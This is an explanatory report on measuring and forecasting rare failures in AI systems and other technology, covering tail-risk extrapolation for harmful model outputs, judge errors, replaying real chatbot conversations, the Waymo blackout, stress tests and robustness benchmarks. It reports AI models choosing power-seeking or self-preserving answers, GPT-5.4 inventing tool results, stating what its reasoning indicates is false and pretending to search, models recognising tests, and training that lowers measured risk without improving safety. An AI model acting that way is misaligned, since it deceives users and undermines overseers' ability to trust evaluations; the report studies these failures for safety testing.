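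The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, ln S becomes a straight line in the tail. Jones and colleagues offer only an informal argument for expecting this distribution, an analogy with how a language model's errors shrink during training, so the case for the line depends mainly on how well it forecasts.

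### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, the researchers chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects and had a language model write 100,000 queries about each. They measured the probability that four Claude models, now several generations old, would answer with a particular harmful sentence. A computer can calculate this from the model's word probabilities without generating any answers. They then used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

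The forecast, which fits a line to the top ten scores, was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for the baseline. If that average and the 72 percent cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A developer who makes a single forecast can't tell which group it belongs to.

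The same line can answer two other questions. One is what share of queries will exceed a given risk. Here the method's average error was about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline, although the researchers measured the probability of a single key word instead of a whole sentence. The other is how likely it is that at least one answer will be harmful:

chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

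The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when the risk from each query is very low. For a million independent queries, each with a one-in-a-million risk, that chance is about 63 percent.

The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same information in other words. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They generated at least 100 answers to each query and checked them for a key word. The forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.5. In some cases, no test query produced the word more than half the time but a later query did, and the method predicted 75 percent of these cases. However, the forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries.

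Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions when developers gave it different instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. But the baseline did about as well for averages and other summaries over sets of ten questions.

None of these experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use means extrapolating by a factor of a million, which the researchers could not check because it would have taken a billion queries.

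### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied how much a model's answers to one query vary. They gave five fairly small models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, 313 harmful requests from a public test called StrongREJECT. They first took the single answer that each model produces by always choosing the likeliest next word, then generated 10,000 random answers per request. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose sharply:

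| Model | Single answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B counts every request that got at least one harmful answer, whether it got one in 10,000 or 5,000, so most of the model's answers may still have been harmless. But someone who can repeat a request many times needs only one success, and an ordinary test with one answer per request would have missed nearly all of these cases.

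Generating 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often. They kept the altered version close to the original to avoid very large importance weights. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, they could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would have a 5 percent chance of including a harmful one.

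The researchers could check only the less extreme estimates. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. The comparison also excluded queries for which plain sampling found no harmful answers. Some estimates are too small to confirm by plain sampling, including one of 5 in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

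*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) develops another sampling technique for the same problem. Angell and colleagues note that its experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, not safety failures.

### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues also used a language model to reword each of 309 of the requests in 25 ways without changing its meaning. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28 percent with the riskiest rewording. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore of little use for predicting what will happen when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

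The researchers then used 30 percent of the reworded requests to forecast the risk in the other 70 percent. If *F* is the share of test queries whose risk is at or below some level, the forecast for *n* new queries is:

chance that at least one exceeds the level = 1 − Fⁿ

If 99.9 percent of test queries have a risk below 10 percent, 1,000 new queries have a 63 percent chance of including at least one above it. The forecasts were accurate, but the task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the new set was little more than twice the size of the test set and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both. The calculation also doesn't extrapolate, so it gives a zero chance of any new query having a higher risk than the riskiest test query.

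### When the test lacks a rare kind of query

Extrapolation can fail if the test didn't include the riskiest kind of query that occurs in use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, built an example in which a model must keep a password secret. About 0.3 percent of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts has an 87 percent chance of containing no such attack, while a set of 891 has a 94 percent chance of containing at least one. If the test contains no attacks, the extrapolated line describes only how risk grows among the ordinary prompts, and the forecast is much too low.

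They also show mathematically that chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast somewhat too high, and that the forecast can be too high or too low if the tail curves instead of following a straight line.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. The error varied with the number of later prompts the forecast covered. At the number that gave each model its largest error, the actual highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

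Those factors are worst cases, and 44 prompts is less than half the size of the smallest test Jones and colleagues used. But the direction of the error is a concern, because Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. A likely reason for the difference is that their queries on each subject all came from one language model following one set of instructions, while real users' prompts are more varied and more likely to include a rare kind.

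Larger tests may improve the forecasts. In a related measurement on one small model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and close to right with 5,000. With 25,000 it was too high, possibly because the researchers had to reuse prompts to get a large enough set of later prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest risks follow the line. In the password example, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, their first attempts left the models replying mostly with asterisks. A gentler version reduced the error by a factor of about three in one small model, which still answered normally. They warn that a model trained this way may learn to lower the measured risk without becoming safer, so testers also need measurements that the training didn't use.

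### Judge errors at low rates

Both Angell and colleagues' method and large-scale testing in general need something to decide which answers are harmful. With millions of answers, this is usually another language model, called a judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out how a judge's errors distort a measured rate. For failures, the relationship is:

judged rate = true rate × share of failures caught + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

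Suppose one answer in 100,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 90 percent of harmful answers but wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. In a million answers, it flags nine of the ten harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. The judged rate is about 100 times the true rate, even though the judge is right 99.9 percent of the time.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same upward bias at low rates and gives a correction, which rearranges the equation:

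true rate = (judged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

To use it, testers need to know how often the judge is wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates this from a small set of answers with known labels, but a small set isn't enough for very rare failures. If people label 10,000 harmless answers and find ten false alarms, the estimated false-alarm rate is uncertain by about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true failure rate in the example. Having people check all 1,009 or so flagged answers would be more practical and would remove the false alarms.

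That check would not recover the failures the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines missed failures in AI agents that carry out transactions for customers over several exchanges, and argues that testers should use the measured miss rate to correct their results. If a judge catches only one failure in five, the true failure rate is five times the confirmed rate.

False alarms by the judge could also have inflated the results of asking each question 10,000 times. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer to 63 percent of requests even if every answer were harmless. The judge's false-alarm rate for Olmo-3-7B was probably no higher than one in 50,000, because random false alarms at that rate would account for all of the model's 17.9 percent. The same rate would explain only a small part of the 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B,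 although the judge may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'.

### Replaying real conversations

If a developer already has an earlier model in use, its real conversations are a better source of test queries than ones invented by a language model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations this way. The researchers remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Automatic judges count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often each will occur after release. The researchers then check the forecast by having the same judges count misbehaviour in the released model's real conversations.

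For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. Some of the rates per 100,000 replies were:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
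| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction of change right 84 percent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They did better than that assumption mainly on behaviours whose rates had changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

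The largest error was for the browser trick, which was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the real service. Even when they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates didn't match those in the real service. They estimate that without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less, although rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next.

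Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still useful for a rough estimate. With either dataset, the forecasts could match the outcomes even if the rates were wrong, because the same judges measured both. A judge that missed half of all failures would halve both figures, and the forecast would look just as accurate.

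Replaying conversations works best for failures that are uncommon but not extremely rare. The researchers calculated that with about 700,000 conversations they could reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least one reply in 35,000. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Even then, if a new model can do things the old one couldn't, the old conversations may contain no requests that reveal how those abilities fail.

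## Testing for shocks that hit every case at once

An accurate failure rate for a single car or conversation doesn't show how many will fail at the same moment. A blackout, a pandemic or a market panic affects thousands of cases at once, and all of them may need help from the same few people. In a test that runs one case at a time, each case gets the helpers' full attention, so the test can't show what happens when there are too few helpers.

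### Correlated failure and the shared fallback

Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless cars, and each needs a remote worker's help once every 100 hours, so the company receives 10 requests an hour. If each request takes one minute, ten workers could answer 600 an hour, so they are idle more than 98 percent of the time. Then a blackout turns off the traffic lights, and each moving car asks for help twice an hour. The 1,000 cars would make 2,000 requests an hour, more than three times as many as the workers could answer.

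The queue stops growing eventually, because a waiting car makes no new requests. It settles when requests arrive as fast as the workers can answer them:

2 × number of cars still driving = 600

At that point only 300 cars are driving and 700 are stopped in the road, waiting an average of 700 ÷ 600 hours, or 70 minutes. With 20 workers, 600 cars would keep driving and the rest would wait about 20 minutes. Yet each car could pass a test at a dark junction if a worker were ready to answer.

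The company may have missed the danger by assuming that its cars fail independently, as the rule of three does. On an ordinary day, the average number of cars receiving help at any moment is one sixth. If failures were independent, the chance that 11 or more cars would need help at a given moment would be less than 1 in 10¹⁶. But a blackout causes many cars to fail together, so the real chance is roughly the chance that a blackout is under way.

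Long-run averages hide the problem too. One six-hour blackout in ten years would raise the average from 10 requests an hour to about 10.1, even if the cars made all 2,000 requests an hour throughout.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

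Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns, but may also ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages. In a larger outage on December 20, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

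In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) adds that a car waits at the junction until a worker answers. The city's side of the events appears in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two documents give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
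| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts to return cars to its depot because its own premises have lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes. |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about the cars. |

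Waymo says that its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals in the first hours. The city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told a hearing that problems began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Both accounts could be right if a few cars got stuck early and many more in the evening. Suspending the service at 5:55 p.m. prevented new trips but did not free the cars already waiting, which may be why the reports peaked afterwards.

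Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, nearly two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and in which the car could not proceed without outside help. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, describes these as more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, but 1,593 is the number of stops, and Waymo notes that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases.

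These counts leave out how long the cars blocked the road, which is the most important measurement. A three-minute stop and a one-hour stop each count once. Waymo declined to give city supervisors the durations.

The same blackout strained the people who would normally deal with a stuck car. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. First responders moved some of the cars themselves on a day when the fire department received 58 percent more calls than average and 911 dispatchers received about 40 percent more. The hotline had already shown signs of trouble on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

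Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If 829 cars in one city asked for help at once, each worker would have about 12 requests. At one minute per request, the last cars would wait about 12 minutes, and cars everywhere else would also wait.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. His account fits the staffing and the late suspension, but the cars' software generated the requests. The fault lay in how the software and the operations combined, and neither a test of the software nor a check of the call centre on a normal day would have exposed it.

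Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so workers might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the support system handles each car separately. Workers who answer requests in the order they arrive could spend their time on cars that other cars are still blocking.

### Waymo's changes and the Fourth of July

Waymo made two main changes. A sudden rise in cars' requests for help at dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there no longer need to ask for help at those lights, according to a product director in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

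Reducing requests can work better than hiring. In the example with 1,000 cars, the company would need at least 34 workers to answer 2,000 requests an hour. If the cars stopped asking in nine cases out of ten, the original ten workers could easily handle the remaining 200. But the change also removes a human check at a time when drivers are confused, so testers need to measure both delays and mistakes at dark junctions.

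On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Many people nearby had lost phone service, and Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection can't get help. He said a few dozen remote workers could not free 100 cars at once even if the cars were connected. The reports don't establish whether the cars lost their connections.

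KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 of the cars were stuck in the only parking area for the display. The president of the firefighters' union described lines of Waymo cars in which the first can't handle the situation and the rest stop behind it. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup matches, so crowds alone don't always cause a breakdown.

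A rehearsal of the December blackout would have tested dark traffic lights, which had little to do with the July problem. A more general exercise, in which many cars in one district need help at once and some can't call for it, would have helped prepare for both.

California passed a law in 2026 that allows fines of up to $10,000 when robotaxis block emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. It also requires stronger remote and local support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). When the law was still a bill, CalMatters summarised one provision as requiring companies to maintain communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. The effect of such a rule depends heavily on how companies calculate that maximum. The company in the example would rarely have more than three sessions at once on ordinary days but would need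 capacity for at least 34 in a blackout.

### When COVID-19 changed the data

The pandemic caused a distribution shift in many places at once. *This is not a drill* (Kahn, 2020) describes its effect on Ocado, a British online grocer. Traffic to its website reached four times its previous 20-year peak. Ocado's security software, which used machine learning to detect unusual behaviour, classified the rush as a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a site with requests. The software moved to block the visitors, but human managers intervened in time.

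Most of those visitors were probably behaving normally. The software could have seemed accurate when tested on one past customer at a time, because it was the number of customers arriving together that was unusual. The mistake would also have affected many real shoppers at once, whereas an ordinary false alarm might block one.

Kahn reports that some AI trading strategies also did much worse than expected. Most of these systems were less than five years old, and their training data may not have included the 2008 financial crisis. Kahn gives no figures for their losses, so this is weaker evidence of how badly the models failed than the Ocado case.

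In a hospital, the shared fallback is the staff who respond to alarms. Suppose software flags 5 percent of 400 patients each day for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If each check takes 15 minutes, the 20 alerts require five hours of work. If a new virus then gives many patients the fever and rapid breathing also seen in sepsis, and the share flagged rises to 20 percent, the 80 alerts require 20 hours, just as the staff's other work increases. A test that reports only the software's accuracy per patient would not measure this extra work.

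### Bank stress tests

Bank regulators developed stress tests for shocks that hit many institutions together. The US Federal Reserve has run them since 2009. It writes a severe but plausible scenario, with figures for unemployment, house prices, share prices and interest rates, and applies it to all the large banks in the test. The main result is how much capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) each bank would have left.

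For example, a bank might have $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-adjusted assets. If the scenario costs it $6 billion, its capital ratio falls from 12 to 6 percent. That is still above the basic minimum of 4.5 percent, so the bank could absorb the loss.

A robotaxi company could run a similar test. The scenario might be a blackout in which a third of a city's traffic lights fail for six hours, phone networks lose half their capacity and each car asks for help twice an hour. Testers would measure how many cars are stuck after each hour, how long ambulances have to wait and how soon traffic recovers. They would not need to know how likely the blackout is. But passing would show only that the company could cope with that scenario, not how likely a breakdown is in any particular year.

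The scenario can also be too mild. In February 2020, the Federal Reserve published a main scenario in which US unemployment peaked at 10 percent. The actual rate reached nearly 15 percent that April.

A harsher version of the same scenario may still miss the next crisis. The main scenario in February 2023 had interest rates falling sharply, as they did in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank failed the following month, after rising rates had reduced the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet subject to the stress test, but the scenario would have prepared it poorly, because falling rates would have raised the value of its bonds. Regulators can guard against this by including scenarios in which important quantities move in the opposite direction from the last crisis.

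### Replaying past crises

Developers can also feed a model the records of a real crisis and compare its decisions with what happened. Such records can include combinations of problems that a scenario writer might overlook, such as a blackout that shuts off traffic lights, cuts power to a robotaxi depot and keeps the fire department busy. Kahn reports that Jay Schuren, a data scientist at DataRobot, advised businesses in 2020 to look for partial precedents in their data, such as Hurricane Sandy or the 1973 oil crisis. Schuren also suggested that data scientists and business experts work together to simulate new situations, such as thousands of customers trying to buy a six-month supply of toilet paper in a week.

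A replay should continue after the peak. A household that buys 26 weeks' worth of toilet paper in one week may buy none for the next 25. A model that has learned from the rush could then order far too much, but if the replay ended with the rush, it would still score well for predicting high demand. Schuren also warned that a model trained on crisis data may treat the crisis as normal.

Records from a smaller fleet can also give false reassurance. If the company in the earlier example tripled its fleet to 3,000 cars but kept ten remote workers, still only 300 cars could keep driving in the blackout. The number of stuck cars would rise from 700 to 2,700, and the average wait from 70 minutes to four and a half hours.

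SFMTA wants robotaxi companies to prepare emergency plans that match the size of their fleets. The companies would test the plans with city agencies in tabletop exercises, where the people responsible talk through an emergency, and in drills on real roads if the city asks. The agency notes that planners often base tabletop exercises on past events. This makes the details realistic, but a city that rehearses only blackouts will learn little about an earthquake that ruptures gas lines and damages the roads residents need to evacuate.

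### The Flash Crash and simulations with feedback

Another weakness of replays is that the recorded world can't react to the model. This matters most in financial markets, where a program's trades change the prices that it and other programs respond to. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions in the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, and created a feedback loop. US regulators later found that one large selling program had set its pace by the recent volume of trading, regardless of price. When other traders responded by trading more, the program sold faster.

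A simple model shows how such a loop grows. Suppose every 1 percent fall in the price triggers sales that push it down by a further *k* percent. Those falls trigger more sales, and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the total is:

total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − k)

A single trading program with a *k* of 0.09 would turn an initial fall of 1 percent into 1.1 percent, which looks harmless. Ten such programs together would have a *k* of 0.9 and turn the same shock into a fall of 10 percent. Testers who approved each program separately would miss nearly all the danger. If *k* reaches 1, the formula no longer gives a limit, and the fall continues until something interrupts it. In 2010, prices began to recover after an exchange automatically paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds.

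Hendrycks and colleagues suggested studying such loops in simulated environments that change in response to a system's outputs. For a market, developers would simulate many trading programs, introduce a shock, and measure how far prices fall and whether they recover. For robotaxis, they would simulate the whole fleet, the other traffic and the remote workers, so that one stopped car could block the next.

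The results depend strongly on how the simulated participants react. If developers estimate *k* at 0.9 when it is really 0.95, they will predict a 10 percent fall, but the market will fall by 20 percent. People may also behave differently in a panic than in the data used to build the simulation. These simulations are therefore safer for comparing safeguards, such as a short trading pause, than for predicting the size of a crash. A safeguard that helps across a wide range of assumed reactions deserves more confidence than one that works only at a single value of *k*.

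### Fault injection

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds. Netflix popularised the approach with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random to check that the service kept running. A robotaxi company could delay all replies from remote workers by ten minutes or cut the connection to every car in a district. It could then measure how many cars pull over safely, how many block a junction and how long the fleet takes to recover once the connection returns.

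The method also suits AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Testers can make a tool fail, respond late or return outdated information. For example, a payment service might charge a customer's card for a booking but fail to send the confirmation. An agent that tries again may charge the customer twice, so testers should check the customer's account instead of relying on the agent's report that the booking succeeded.

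When many agents share a service, behavior that helps one agent can harm the group. Suppose a booking service fails under 1,000 simultaneous requests, and each agent immediately retries up to three times. The retries may bring the total to 4,000 requests before the service recovers. Waiting for random, increasingly long intervals between retries would spread out the load. But in a test with one agent and a brief fault, immediate retries would look better because the agent would finish the task sooner. Testers therefore need to inject the fault into many agents' tools at the same time.

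Engineers can only inject faults they have thought of, and breaking one component at a time won't reproduce a day when the traffic lights, a depot and a hotline all fail together. Tests on live systems can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Starting with a few cars limits the risk but may leave the shared fallback with spare capacity. In a blackout, 50 cars that each ask for help twice an hour would make 100 requests an hour, which ten workers could easily answer. To reproduce the shortage that 1,000 cars would face, the drill would have to limit the workers to 30 answers an hour.

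## What listed events reveal about unlisted ones

Every test described so far covers events that somebody thought of. Developers hope that a system that copes with listed events will also cope better with unlisted ones. There are good arguments for and against expecting this, and some of the most direct evidence comes from image recognition.

### Why practice might carry over

Different events often create the same difficulty. For example, a delivery van or a parade float can block a self-driving car's view of a traffic officer. If the car has learned to remember the officer's last signal when a van blocks its view, it should also do so when a float does, even if no test builder thought of floats.

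A good score may also reflect general ability. A model that recognises people in any posture and any light has an advantage in nearly every street scene, whether or not the benchmark lists it.

Fallback behaviour, what a system does when it can't operate normally, seems especially likely to carry over to unlisted events. A car that can pull over safely after losing its connection can do so whether the cause was a blackout, a crowded phone network or something nobody foresaw, so the test has to reproduce the lost connection but not its cause.

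### How developers tune to the list

Developers who know the list can raise the score without removing the underlying weakness. If they add a special rule for officers hidden by vans, the car will pass the van test but may still fail with the float. Its score will be the same as if it had learned to remember signals.

Test builders can check whether a system has been tuned to the listed events by hiding some events from its developers. Suppose a list has 20 kinds of event, the developers see 15, and their self-driving car at first fails in 40 percent of trials on both groups. After months of work, it fails in only 5 percent of trials on the 15 known events. If its failure rate on the five hidden events has fallen to 10 percent, most of the improvement carried over, but if that rate is still 35 percent, most of the improvement came from tuning to the known events.

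This method probably overestimates transfer to truly unforeseen events, because the same people thought of all 20. Events that look alike may also have little in common. In the hurricane experiment, training on strong storms from another ocean basin helped, while training on mid-latitude storms with equally low pressure did not.

A good score can also make people less careful. In *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012) call Iceland the most notable case of false reassurance, because its banks' stress tests came just before a liquidity crisis. A robotaxi company that trusts its score might expand into new cities. If its cars then meet three times as many unlisted events but fail at half the previous rate, total failures still rise by 50 percent.

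*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a system hard on anticipated events can even make it worse at unanticipated ones, because the system learns to rely on whatever stays constant in training. The paper gives the example of an aircraft that carries just enough fuel to reach its destination, which is a small advantage on a normal day, although spare fuel helps in many emergencies, including ones nobody predicted. A training process that rewarded efficiency on a fixed list of flights would eliminate the spare fuel unless a flight on the list needed it.

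### Artificial corruptions and natural shifts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), the largest early study of transfer, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as added noise, simulated fog and adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to make a model fail. Others were natural, with unaltered photographs from a different source, such as ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.

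Models that do better on ordinary images usually do better on shifted ones too, so a high score on shifted images may just reflect a better model. Taori and colleagues therefore measured what they call effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy expected from the ordinary score

The expected accuracy is an estimate based on 78 standard models. If standard models that score 80 percent on ordinary images typically score 68 percent on shifted ones, a model that scores 80 percent on ordinary images and 71 percent on shifted ones has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

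Effective robustness to artificial corruptions, such as blur and noise, was a poor guide to effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, which accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation between models. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05, which is practically zero.

Training for one problem sometimes helped with similar ones. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks did 5 to 7 points better than expected at giving consistent answers across neighbouring video frames, which also differ only slightly. But this training lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that, on average, they still did worse on the frames than comparable models without it. Training on artificially altered images also helped models recognise objects in paintings and sculptures, by 11 points in one case.

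Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. In the best case, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but another model trained on 300 million images showed no benefit. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes a similar pattern beyond ImageNet, where even methods that excelled on artificial tasks lost much of their accuracy on WILDS, a collection of ten real-world data sets that includes satellite and tissue images.

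### Larger models and new distortions

Models in 2020 learned mostly from ImageNet's clean photographs, while later models learned from huge collections of web images that already include blurred, noisy and foggy pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note that a high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model has seen such corruptions before. They also cite a 2021 finding that some training methods improved ImageNet-C scores only because the altered training images resembled the test's corruptions.

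Li and colleagues built a new test from six distortions that rarely occur even on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. They tested 58 models, along with 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best person overall, and were far ahead on stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. But people did better than every model on the strongest version of a distortion that breaks the picture into bent vertical lines.

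This is good evidence that general ability can carry over to unfamiliar distortions. But ImageNet-C would have been a poor way to identify the best models, because their scores on it had levelled off near the top while their scores on the new distortions varied widely. The models in the study are now several generations old.

The researchers also showed how much a model can gain from practice on the exact test. They gave one model extra training on other photographs with the same six distortions:

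| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |

Training on the six kinds of distorted image raised average accuracy on them from 57 to 88 percent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 99.8 to 99.2 percent. Li and colleagues ran this experiment to check that the distorted images were still recognisable, and they ask developers not to train on the test. Someone who saw only the 88 percent could not tell whether the model handled strange images well in general or had been trained on these six kinds.

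### Benchmarks that reward misleading cues

A benchmark can also give its best score to the wrong model. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. Such a model could miss untreated patients, who have no tube and most need a diagnosis.

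Researchers call a cue like the tube a spurious correlation because it goes with the right answer in the training data but not everywhere else. Models that rely on such a cue should fail on shifted data. Yet on many popular benchmarks, the models with the best ordinary scores also do best on the shifted images, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Some researchers took this as a sign that misleading cues rarely matter in practice.

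Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, offer a different explanation. In many of these benchmarks, the misleading cue never points to the wrong answer in the shifted images, so a model that uses every available cue gets the top score, although the benchmark was supposed to penalise it. They call such benchmarks misspecified, and they found the problem in several data sets from WILDS and DomainBed, another widely used collection.

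Some benchmarks contain the revealing cases but report only an average score, which can hide failures on them. Suppose a test has 1,000 lung images, 100 of which show a collapsed lung without a tube. A model that relies on the tube gets 96 percent of the other 900 right but only 20 percent of these 100, or 88.4 percent overall. A model that examines the lung gets 87 percent of both groups right. The model that relies on the tube ranks higher but misses 80 untreated patients, compared with 13 for the other.

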